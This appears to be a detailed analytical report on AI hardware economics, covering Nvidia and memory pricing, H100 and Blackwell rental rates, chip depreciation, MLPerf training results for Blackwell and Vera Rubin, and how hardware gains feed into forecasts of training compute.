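Nvidia also charges some customers more for networking than others. Nishball and colleagues surveyed GPU cloud providers and found that one Nvidia switch could cost a neocloud twice what a hyperscaler paid. In their comparison, paying 94% more for networking raised the total capital cost by only 10%.

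### Memory makers take a larger share

Morgan Stanley's estimates for Vera Rubin suggest that buyers keep less of the gain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports that the bank expects a hyperscaler to pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. The Vera Rubin rack would cost almost twice as much and be 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, or 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the cost of ownership rises by only about half between the same two systems. Hosting and power explain some of the difference, but the two estimates are probably also based on different rack prices.

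Memory accounts for about $1.6 million, or about 43%, of the rack price increase that Morgan Stanley estimates. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the memory in each rack at $2,001,600, up 435%. (The GB300 rack's memory cost about $374,000, which matches a 435% increase, not the 485% in the other headline.) The GPUs add a little less, rising from roughly $35,000 to $55,000 each.

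Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the memory that AI servers use. They have raised output, but demand has grown faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and that analysts projected another 58% to 63% in the second. Together those increases would triple the price in six months. The price of high-bandwidth memory rose much less, with HBM3E up by about 20% for 2026. But high-bandwidth memory takes roughly four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, so producing more of it makes ordinary DRAM scarcer.

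Nvidia can add its own margin to the memory it resells. If it kept a 75% margin on memory, each extra dollar of cost would add four dollars to the price. Nishball and colleagues consider 60% a reasonable margin for the removable memory modules in Vera Rubin. At that margin, each extra dollar of cost would add $2.50. A rack has about 54 terabytes of this memory. At their assumed cost of $10 per gigabyte, Nvidia would pay $540,000 for it and charge $1.35 million. When memory costs raise the price of a rack, part of the increase can therefore go to Nvidia rather than the memory makers.

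Reports of higher prices in 2027 go back to two news stories. In one, published on 22 August 2026 and carried by Fortune, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the process who said that companies building servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others had told their customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipping from early 2027, including Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

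The other story comes from *The Information*. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, relays its figures of about 17% and at least $5 billion in extra hardware costs for a one-gigawatt data centre. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs and benefits if readers don't buy their own. The 17% figure is close to Bloomberg's, but it is weaker evidence because it is second-hand.

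A 15% price rise cuts the hardware a dollar buys by 13%, which cancels about five months of growth at 40% a year. The cost of a GPU-hour rises by less, because power and hosting costs don't rise with the hardware price. If hardware makes up 60% of the hourly cost, a 17% increase in its price raises that cost by about 10%.

### Google and Amazon pay less for their own chips

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, although their manufacturing partners also charge a margin. Epoch AI bases its scores for TPUs and Trainium on what Google and Amazon pay to procure the chips.

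Procurement cost is a sensible measure of what an additional TPU costs Google, although it excludes the cost of design. An outside developer usually rents TPU time, and the rent has to cover Google's design work, data centres and profit. On Epoch AI's scale, the group of chips that includes most TPUs scored 3.01 at the end of 2025, against 1.76 for the GB200. If Google sold a chip with a score of 3.01 at a 42% margin, its score would fall to 1.76, the same as the GB200's.

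That margin is well below Nvidia's 75%, so it isn't an extreme assumption. TPUs can still be a reasonable deal for outsiders, since someone who rents a GB200 also pays the cloud company's margin. A fair comparison for an outside developer would use rental prices for both chips under contracts of the same length. Google and Amazon also depend on the same three memory makers, which limits how much their own chips protect them from rising prices.

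### Rents rose for an ageing chip

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 0.43 of an H100-hour in March, down 28% from 0.59 in October. Analysts had expected H100 rents to keep falling as the more cost-effective Blackwell chips arrived.

The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range covering the middle half of prices, and the midpoints match the figures of $1.70 and $2.35.

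| Period | One-year H100 contracts, per hour | Midpoint | H100-hours for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | 328 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | 426 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | 513 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | 588 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | 563 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | 426 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | 417 |

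By March 2026, rents were back to their level of almost two years earlier. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants for its contract index and also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but isn't a neutral observer. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) also relays an increase for China since October 2025, though a smaller one.

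SemiAnalysis traces the rise first to demand. Customers were using more AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, and generating more images and video, while newly funded AI companies were also looking for GPUs. Then memory prices jumped in January 2026, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had increased. Some neoclouds delayed or cancelled purchases because the expected returns no longer justified them, which kept new chips off the market. Large laboratories also renewed their leases on old H100s. By March, hardly anyone could find spare H100s, and customers had already booked the capacity due to open before August or September.

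No later figures continue the one-year series exactly. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for neocloud transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, used data from the company Ornn to estimate that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reports the firm's estimates of a 120% rise for the B200 and a 160% rise for the H200, which has the same peak throughput as the H100 but more memory. Someone renting an H200 for its arithmetic was therefore paying more because something other than arithmetic was scarce.

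Blackwell rents may have started to fall in November. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays a SemiAnalysis estimate that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% that month. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters late in the month from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents for large, well-connected blocks of GPUs are rising. He has an interest in saying so because he has GPUs to rent out. But large and small clusters are different products, so rents for large clusters could be rising while rents for small ones fall.

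Even after the cut, small customers were paying far more for Blackwell than its speed alone would justify. At $10 an hour, a Blackwell GPU costs 3.6 times the H100's transaction price but is about 2.5 times as fast at 8 or 16 bits. In the advertised August rates that Narahari cites, the B300 cost $7.98 an hour and the H100 $3.38, a ratio of 2.4. At those rates, the company renting out the GPUs keeps nearly all the gain in peak throughput.

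### Four years of use or six

The assumed useful life changes the calculated cost of a chip-hour even when nobody pays a different amount. Spread over six years instead of four, the H100's $31,250 comes to 59 cents an hour instead of 89. If the other costs stay at 53 cents, the total falls from $1.42 to $1.12, and each dollar buys 26% more chip time.

Andreessen Horowitz found that in October 2026, every GPU it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a straight-line decline over six years would imply. Even the A100, which went on sale in 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January. These rising rents count against a criticism that, according to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts made until late 2025. They objected to cloud companies depreciating GPUs over six years because they expected better chips to make old ones nearly worthless well before then.

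The result depends heavily on the date. If the H100's one-year rent had started at $3.05 in early 2023 and fallen in a straight line to zero over six years, it would have been about $1.78 in October 2025. The actual rent was 4% lower. Six months later the line would have reached $1.53, but the actual rent was $2.40, or 57% higher, because demand had risen.

Contract renewals are better evidence of how long a chip stays useful than one year's rents. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals run through 2028. Those chips will be about five years old by then. An H100's working life therefore looks longer than four years, and six years is plausible if demand stays strong. A large new supply of Blackwell and Rubin chips could still make old chips lose value quickly.

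A frontier developer can still make money from a chip after its roughly four years in frontier training, by using it for inference or renting it out. If an H100 earned $1.00 an hour for two more years and still cost 53 cents an hour to run, it would bring in about $8,200 after costs, roughly a quarter of the original outlay. Rising rents thus lower the net cost of the first four years by raising the chip's later resale or rental value.

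### Owners, contract holders and short-term renters

The same budget buys very different amounts of compute depending on how a laboratory gets its chips. This is how much H100 time $10 million would pay for:

| Position | Price per hour | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that owns its chips, July 2026 | $1.17 | 8.5 million |
| One-year contract signed in October 2025 | $1.70 | 5.9 million |
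| One-year contract signed in March 2026 | $2.35 | 4.3 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | 2.8 million |

A rise in rents doesn't reduce the compute an owner gets from chips it has already bought, but the owner gives up more rental income by using them itself. The owner also bears the risk that its chips will sit idle or become outdated, and it pays the new price when it buys more.

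A laboratory on a long contract pays the agreed price until the contract ends. SemiAnalysis finds that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often for 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more. These deals cost much less per hour than short rentals. Nishball and colleagues use a five-year GB300 rent of about $3.50 an hour, less than half the advertised August rate for a B300. In return, the laboratory commits billions of dollars and often pays part of it in advance. If rents fall, it must keep paying the higher price, as anyone who signed a long H100 contract in early 2023 would have found by 2025.

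Smaller laboratories more often rent for one to three years, so the 28% loss affected them sooner. Some frontier companies are exposed too. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing through 2029, but Musk describes the agreements as relatively short-term, and either side can end them. In November 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to renew one lease of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX then offered those chips to new tenants for around $5 an hour, while Ornn's transaction price was $6.53.

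## How much faster do new generations train models in practice?

Vera Rubin's peak throughput at 8 bits is 3.5 times the GB300's. In its first public training tests, in November 2026, it was about twice as fast as the GB300 on one model and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on six others. It costs its owner about 1.5 times as much per hour, so on most of those tests a dollar bought about as much training as it did on the GB300. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was larger. About a year after Blackwell reached customers in volume, it trained a large model three times as fast per chip as Hopper, at 1.6 times the cost.

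### What MLPerf measures

These results come from *MLPerf Training*, a suite of tests from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. The tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Companies test their own systems and submit the times for peer review. MLCommons (2026) counted 24 organisations and 95 different systems in v6.0, the June 2026 round. Because every submission has to reach the target quality, a company gains nothing by using arithmetic so imprecise that the model needs far more data to learn. That makes the suite more useful to a buyer than any data sheet, although it doesn't include prices.

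The tests are very short. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* notes that companies train only part of each model. The DeepSeek-V3 test takes 1,024 GB300 chips eight minutes. At the speed Nvidia reported in June, they would process about 3 billion tokens in that time, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train the real model. A run this short can't reveal a loss of quality late in training, which is when the gap widened in Nvidia's long 4-bit experiment. It will also almost never run into a hardware failure. Reflection's Beam run needed 103 recoveries in about 3.2 million chip-hours, or one every 31,000 chip-hours, while this test uses only about 137.

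The training recipe also affects training time. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), a collection of statements by participating companies, includes an example from the server maker HPE. HPE first needed 475 minutes to train Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B to the target on one GB300 rack. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase of training with smaller updates, cut that to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch (the amount of data the model sees before each update) then cut it to 50. HPE did this in the open division, which allows such changes. All the comparisons between generations below use results from the closed division, where everyone trains the same reference model.

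Even in MLPerf, the companies tune their software for the models in the suite. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia gained 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware since the previous round, depending on the model, and AMD gained about 20%. An ordinary customer may not get the same speed. Patel and Nishball found that utilisation on one of Google Cloud's older H100 services was 10% below average for models of about 70 billion parameters, and 15% to 20% below average for a mixture-of-experts model.

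### DeepSeek-V3 on four kinds of system

MLPerf has no official figure for performance per chip, so analysts calculate it from training times. Comparisons are most reliable when the systems have the same number of chips. The table shows how many minutes different systems took on the DeepSeek-V3 test.

| Chips | GB200, June 2026 | GB300, June 2026 | GB300, November 2026 | Vera Rubin, November 2026 |
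|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | – | – | 31.96 | 16.12 |
| 512 | 27.61 | – | – | – |
| 1,024 | – | – | 8.03 | 4.14 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 4.83 | 3.09 | – | – |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.53 | – |
| 10,240 | – | – | 1.38 | – |

The comparison between Vera Rubin and the GB300 looks sound. Nvidia (2026) ran both systems with 1,024 chips, and Vera Rubin trained 1.94 times as fast. A separate GB300 result from Google suggests that Nvidia did not inflate this ratio by tuning the older system poorly. Google's run took 31.96 minutes on 256 chips, almost exactly four times the 8.03 minutes that Nvidia's GB300 run took with four times as many chips.

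Adding chips to a test of fixed size brings diminishing returns. Using 16 times as many GB200s, 8,192 instead of 512, made training only 8.3 times as fast. CoreWeave, the cloud company that produced the June GB300 times, got 2.7 times the speed from four times the chips, though it calls its scaling "near-linear". Real training is less affected, because developers usually run larger jobs on larger clusters. When Patel and Nishball increased the size of the job along with the cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, utilisation on H100s stayed at about 54% from 576 chips to 2,304.

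### Speed-ups and what they cost

The table below shows each measured speed-up divided by the ratio of new to old ownership cost. That ratio is also the break-even speed-up, at which a dollar buys as much training as before. The costs are the July 2026 estimates for hyperscalers.

| Step | Test | Speed-up per chip | Break-even | Training per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell, mid-2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.1× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
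| Hopper to Blackwell, November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3× | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| GB200 to GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4× to 1.7× | 1.24× | 1.1× to 1.3× |
| GB200 to GB300 | Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.2× | 1.24× | about 1.0× |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.94× | 1.55× | 1.26× |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Six other tests | 1.4× to 1.6× | 1.55× | 0.9× to 1.04× |
| GB200 to Vera Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7× | 1.92× | 1.4× |
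| GB200 to Vera Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9× | 1.92× | 1.0× |

In the November 2025 round, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs finished the Llama 3.1 405B test in 18.79 minutes. Nvidia says this was three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs in an earlier submission. Blackwell's lead was only about 2.1 times in the previous round, before 4-bit training and other software changes raised its speed per chip by 42%. For the step from Hopper to Blackwell, the table uses the costs of the H100 and the GB200.

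Judged by its specifications, the GB300 is worse value than the GB200 at 8 and 16 bits, but it was better value for training DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia attributes the speed-up to a higher power budget and more memory, which lets developers split the model over fewer chips and avoid recalculating values they had no room to store. The higher power budget also suggests that the GB300 draws more than the 1,100 watts estimated for the B300. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the speed-up was only about 1.2 times. That figure is approximate because it comes from dividing the GB200-to-Rubin ratio by Nvidia's GB300-to-Rubin ratio.

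Vera Rubin passes its break-even point comfortably only on DeepSeek-V3. Two of the other tests, gpt-oss 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, are about 4% above break-even, and the remaining four are 3% to 9% below it. CoreWeave calculated the comparisons with the GB200 from its own submissions of both systems. These results assume SemiAnalysis' cost of $3.57 an hour for Vera Rubin. Morgan Stanley's estimates of rack prices imply that hardware costs doubled. If ownership costs had doubled too, even the DeepSeek-V3 result would be slightly below break-even.

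Even where a chip's cost is unknown, training times show the relative price at which it breaks even. On 8,192 chips, Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, took 1.70 minutes and the GB300 took 1.53. Ironwood is therefore the better buy for this model if an hour on it costs less than 90% of an hour on the GB300, or about $2.08. AMD reports that the MI355X is 3.5 times as fast as the MI300X on a fine-tuning test, so the newer chip pays off unless it costs more than 3.5 times as much per hour. AMD's comparison also includes a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit precision and a year of software work.

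### Waiting for memory

Every chip has a balance point, the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so its balance point is about 290 operations per byte. If a calculation does fewer operations per byte than that (a low *arithmetic intensity*), the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because memory can't move data fast enough.

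| Chip | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per byte | 29 | 139 | 200 | 291 | 313 | 182 to 208 |

The balance point rose by about 30% a year from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, which made memory a tighter constraint. About two-thirds of the rise, on a log scale, came when the V100 added Tensor Cores. Since then the balance point has grown by about 11% a year. With Rubin it falls at 16 bits because the memory is so much faster, but at 8 bits it rises from 625 to around 800 to 900.

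Large matrix multiplications easily meet this threshold because they reuse each number many times. For two *n* × *n* matrices at 16 bits, the intensity is *n*/3 (2*n*³ operations for 6*n*² bytes read and written), so matrices must be about 870 numbers wide to meet it on an H100. Splitting a model over many chips makes the pieces smaller. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has layers 12,288 numbers wide, so splitting each layer over the eight H100s in a server would leave slices 1,536 wide. Patel and Nishball found it better to split over four chips, with slices 3,072 wide, even though the links could connect all eight.

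Other steps always run far below the chip's peak speed. Normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, does perhaps ten operations on a number that takes two bytes to read and two to write. At 2.5 operations per byte, an H100 would reach less than 1% of its peak. Engineers can merge such steps with a neighbouring multiplication, which keeps the numbers on the chip between steps. Nvidia did this for the June 2026 tests and also stopped the GPUs from having to wait for the CPU. Together, the changes made training more than 8% faster on DeepSeek-V3 and 93% faster on the much smaller gpt-oss 20B.

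Memory alone doesn't explain why Vera Rubin fell so far short of its 3.5-fold gain in peak 8-bit speed, because its memory bandwidth is also at least 2.4 times the GB300's. Several tests gained even less than the 1.6-fold increase in its 16-bit peak. Power may be part of the reason. The benchmarking company Krai, in a statement published by MLCommons, found that a fine-tuning test took 30% to 35% longer on GH200s drawing 510 watts each than on H200s drawing 700, though both are Hopper chips. Immature software is another likely cause. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, expects performance to keep climbing, although the company calls Vera Rubin's software "already highly mature".

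### Waiting for other chips

Chips also sit idle while they wait for results from other chips. In *pipeline parallelism*, for example, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group, so the slowest group holds up the rest. Nvidia's engineers gained 4% on DeepSeek-V3 by evening out the work between groups, and another 8% by sending nearly all the traffic between experts while the chips were calculating.

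That traffic is the main problem with mixture-of-experts models, which is why the 72-chip rack helps them so much. The effect shows up in the share of peak 8-bit throughput each system reaches.

| System and model | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3.1 405B (conventional) | about 850 | 43% |
| H100, DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 368 | 19% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 1,648 | 33% |

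DeepSeek-V3 got less than half the utilisation of a conventional model on H100s, but made up more than half of the gap on GB300s. The GB300 is therefore about 4.5 times as fast as the H100 on this model, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The GB300 costs 2.0 times as much to own, so a dollar buys 2.3 times as much training.

The larger rack doesn't account for all of this difference, because the GB300 also has more than three times the H100's memory and the two figures come from different software versions. But the contrast with conventional models is large, and it fits the explanation that Nvidia's engineers give for the H100's difficulties. A larger rack is likely to help less with training conventional models. Rack size also gives Vera Rubin no advantage over the GB300, since both connect 72 chips, though Rubin's links are 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

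### Old chips keep getting faster

Patel and Nishball trained GPT-3 on the same 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation at 16 bits rose from 34% to 54%. This made training about 1.6 times as fast, a gain as large as some new generations deliver. At 8 bits, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, which cut the cost of training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000. Nvidia's engineers had rewritten the routines for matrix multiplication and reduced the number of streaming multiprocessors needed to handle communication.

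Similarly, the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip in three months of 2026. These gains don't continue forever. Training Llama 3 8B on H100s barely got faster between November 2024 and April 2025, about two years after Hopper's mass deployment began.

A comparison between chips therefore depends on how mature each one's software is. Suppose a well-tuned A100 reaches 50% of its 16-bit peak, or 156 trillion operations per second. The H100 reached 336 trillion on the GPT-3 test in January 2024 and 534 trillion in December:

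336 ÷ 156 ≈ 2.2 in January

534 ÷ 156 ≈ 3.4 in December

Epoch AI's prices for early 2023 put the H100 at about 2.5 times the cost of an A100. At that price, the H100 was poor value for 16-bit training in January but good value by December. With 8-bit training, it was already good value in January, when it reached about 584 trillion operations per second, or 3.7 times the A100's speed. The 50% is an assumption, and these are not MLPerf results, but the H100's improvement over the year comes from measurements.

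The opposite mistake is to compare a new chip with results from an older chip's outdated software, which makes the new chip look too good. Vera Rubin finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes with 1,024 chips. The GB300 results from June imply a time of up to 11 minutes with the same number of chips, which would make Vera Rubin as much as 2.7 times as fast. Compared with a GB300 running November's software, it is 1.94 times as fast. The threefold gain from Hopper to Blackwell may also be overstated, because Nvidia compared new Blackwell results with an older Hopper submission. Hopper's software was already mature by the time of that submission, so the error is probably small.

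### From first shipments to frontier runs

The GB200 made up 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large training run on it. Developers were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for their frontier models. The delay was at least eight months, and Patel and Nishball thought it was only slightly longer than for earlier generations.

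One reason was the copper backplane that connects the 72 chips in a rack. It kept failing even after long testing, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults were inadequate. The backplane makes a GB200 very good at mixture-of-experts models, but it also lets one fault disrupt many chips.

Failures can cancel a speed-up quickly. If Blackwell was 2.1 times as fast as Hopper and cost 1.6 times as much, it stayed ahead only while its share of productive time was at least 76% of Hopper's. In Reflection's Beam run, that share was 77% overall and 92% near the end. Applying the lower figure to a new system and the higher one to a mature system gives

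2.1 × 0.77 ÷ 0.92 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.1

so most of the apparent gain of 1.3 disappears. At the later speed-up of three times, the new system would still be well ahead.

Later statements from developers show that they regularly train models on Blackwell, though mostly below the frontier. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Midjourney trained version 8 of its image model on a Blackwell cluster, that Cohere trained three times as fast on the GB200, and that Thinking Machines Lab doubled its training and serving speeds on the GB300. These speedups are reported by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the Thinking Machines Lab figure compares the GB300 only with unnamed "prior-generation GPUs".

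Technical reports on other models are better evidence. Training Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 6,144 GB300s. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used native 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. Both models came out in 2026, and both used far less compute than Gemini Ultra, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few companies disclose which chips trained their largest models, so it is hard to date the first frontier-scale run on Blackwell more precisely than some time after August 2025.

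Vera Rubin is at an earlier stage. Its largest MLPerf system had 1,024 chips, a tenth as many as Nvidia's largest GB300 entry. If Vera Rubin takes as long as the GB200 did, frontier runs on it are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027. An eight-month wait is about a sixth of a four-year working life, but owners lose less than a sixth of the chips' value because they can use them for smaller runs and inference in the meantime.

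### Why inference gains are so much larger

The most striking claims for new chips, up to 30 or 35 times the previous generation, are about inference. For example, Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3, a large open model, on agent tasks. The Vera Rubin result was provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified it.

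| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56 | 50 |

The gain per chip is 28 times. For each token a finished model writes, the chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory. With a single user, a 16-bit parameter takes two bytes to read and is used in only two operations, which is far too little arithmetic per byte to keep any modern chip busy. Serving many users together lets them share each read, but it also makes every user wait longer. The comparison requires at least 50 tokens per second for each user. Under that requirement, Vera Rubin could handle 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 system only 48, so the GB300's arithmetic units must have been idle most of the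 time.

The gain depends heavily on that speed requirement. HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in a different set of inference tests, about the same as its gain on DeepSeek-V3 training.

Pretraining has no users waiting for the next token. The text already exists, so the chips can process millions of tokens together and use each parameter many times after reading it. A GB300 already turns about a third of its 8-bit peak into useful work this way, and there isn't room for a gain of 30 times. Even if Rubin ran at its full 4-bit peak with no losses at all, it would be only

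35,000 ÷ 1,648 ≈ 21

times as fast as the GB300 is on DeepSeek-V3.

Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. If generation takes 70% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, while the rest becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 10 + 0.3 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 3.9

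The November 2026 round was the first to include a test of this kind, using Qwen 3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model. On 64 chips, Vera Rubin was 1.4 times as fast as the GB300, which was one of its two weakest results. Assuming the same 70% share, generation would have sped up by only about 1.3 times.

A developer generating training data wants as many answers per hour as possible and doesn't need each one to appear at 50 tokens per second, so the old chips can work on large batches. This removes the disadvantage they have in the Kimi K3 comparison. Hardwareluxx also found that adding chips helped much less on this test than on DeepSeek-V3, with both the GB300 and Vera Rubin, and suspects limits in how well the work can be divided. Better scheduling can recover some of the loss. Google ran generation and learning at the same time on 640 Ironwood chips, and the chips doing the learning spent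 less than 3% of their time waiting.

The large inference gains could matter more when each answer is very long. An agent that works through hundreds of steps has to finish each one before starting the next, so a single slow answer can hold up the whole training step, no matter how many others run in parallel. The only public test so far lasts minutes and is little guide to how often that happens in frontier training.

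## Why must forecasts count hardware gains as well as spending?

A developer that doubles its training budget every year spends 16 times as much after four years. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, close to the long-run trend in peak throughput per dollar, its compute grows much more:

(2 × 1.4)⁴ ≈ 61

A forecast that counted only spending would be too low by a factor of almost four. If the budget stayed flat, it would show no growth, even though ten years of hardware gains would give the developer about 29 times as much compute.

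| Yearly gain per dollar | Budget doubles every year, after 4 years | Flat budget, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 1× |
| 27.5% | 42× | 11× |
| 40% | 61× | 29× |
| 49% | 79× | 54× |

Forecasts that leave out hardware gains also predict compute milestones too late. If budgets double every year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes ten years from spending alone, but 6.7 years with a hardware gain of 40% a year. That hardware gain accounts for about a third of the growth in compute (on a log scale) when budgets double every year, and nearly two-thirds when they grow by 20% a year.

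All these rates describe peak throughput per dollar of chip price. A forecast of completed training runs needs a lower rate when prices, rents or immature software reduce the gain, as in most of Vera Rubin's first training tests.

### Splitting up past growth

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16 bits when they opened. The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5 times a year and their hardware cost, after inflation, 1.9 times a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by

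2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3 times a year.

The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Total cost grew faster than the number of chips, so the cost per chip rose about 19% a year. On a log scale, that increase offset more than a third of the gain in performance per chip.

The growth rate of 1.3 mostly reflects the chip prices in Epoch AI's database, so it is not independent evidence about hardware prices. For most systems, Pilz and colleagues estimated the cost by multiplying a chip's listed price by fixed factors for the rest of the server, the network and a bulk discount. Because these factors are fixed, they cancel out of the growth rate.

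A comparison of two machines gives a much lower figure. Summit, the US government system that led the field in 2019, had 27,648 V100s and cost about $200 million. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025 and cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus was 57 times as fast and cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 9% a year. Summit was unusually cheap because its buyer reportedly got close to half off the price of the GPUs. It was also far larger than the trend for its time would suggest. A growth rate based on only two machines is unreliable, and a large discount on one of them can distort it substantially.

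Training compute grew faster than the performance of these systems. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models is 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, whose duration grew 1.4 times a year:

2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5

That leaves a factor of 1.2 a year to explain. Companies do nearly all frontier training, and their leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, faster than those of governments and universities. Epoch AI also counts a training run's FLOP at whatever precision the developer used, so the comparable measure of a supercomputer is its highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. On that measure, the leading company systems grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2.

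| Source of growth in training compute | Factor per year | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9 | 45% |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 1.32 | 19% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 23% |
| Faster growth of company systems | 1.08 | 5% |
| Lower precision | 1.11 | 7% |
| Total | 4.2 | 100% |

The exact match is partly luck. Pilz and colleagues also calculated how fast a system each of the largest runs would have needed, assuming 40% utilisation, and found that this speed grew 3.4 times a year instead of 3.0. The difference isn't statistically significant, but combined with longer runs, it would imply that training compute grew 4.8 times a year. The precision row is also uncertain, because some systems supported 8-bit arithmetic years before developers trained with it.

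Still, the table shows roughly how much a spending-only forecast misses. At 4.2 times a year, training compute grows 1,300-fold in five years. Without the rows for performance per dollar and lower precision, it grows about 200-fold.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for many more years. If their duration keeps growing 1.4 times a year, the largest runs in 2030 will last about 16 months, and newer chips and methods would surpass the ones a run started with before it finished. If durations stop growing, growth in training compute will slow to about 3 times a year unless developers build larger systems to compensate.

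### Training costs are not training compute

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated the cost of hardware and energy for the final training runs of 41 frontier models, and found that this cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The most expensive run was for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, at $40 million. If the trend continued, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

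A billion-dollar training run 3.8 years after GPT-4 would cost 25 times as much as GPT-4 did. If hardware improves by 40% a year, each dollar would buy about 3.6 times as much compute by then, so the run would use about 90 times as much compute as GPT-4.

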